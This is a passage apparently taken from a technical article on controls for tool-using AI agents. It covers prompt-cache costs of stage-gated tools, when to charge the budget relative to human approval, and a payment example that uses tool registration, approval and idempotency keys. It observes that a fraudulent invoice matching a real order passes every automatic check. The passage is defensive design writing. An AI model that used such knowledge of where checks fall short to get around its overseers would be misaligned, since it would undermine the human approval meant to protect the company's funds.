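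The controls conflict in smaller ways too. Changing the available tools at each stage can invalidate the provider's prompt cache. A harness can avoid this by keeping the definitions in place and refusing calls at the wrong stage, but the model then uses tokens on those calls. If the harness charges the budget before asking for approval, that money is unavailable while a person decides, but if it charges afterwards, the balance may have run out by the time the approval arrives.

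A payment can use most of these controls together. The registry ties `pay_invoice` to the company's own server, and the tool becomes available only after the agent has matched the invoice to an order. A person approves the payee and the amount, and the harness reserves the cost of the call. The service then uses a key containing the invoice number, so a retry can't pay the invoice twice. If a fraudulent invoice matches a real order, it passes every automatic check, and only the person approving the payment can stop it.
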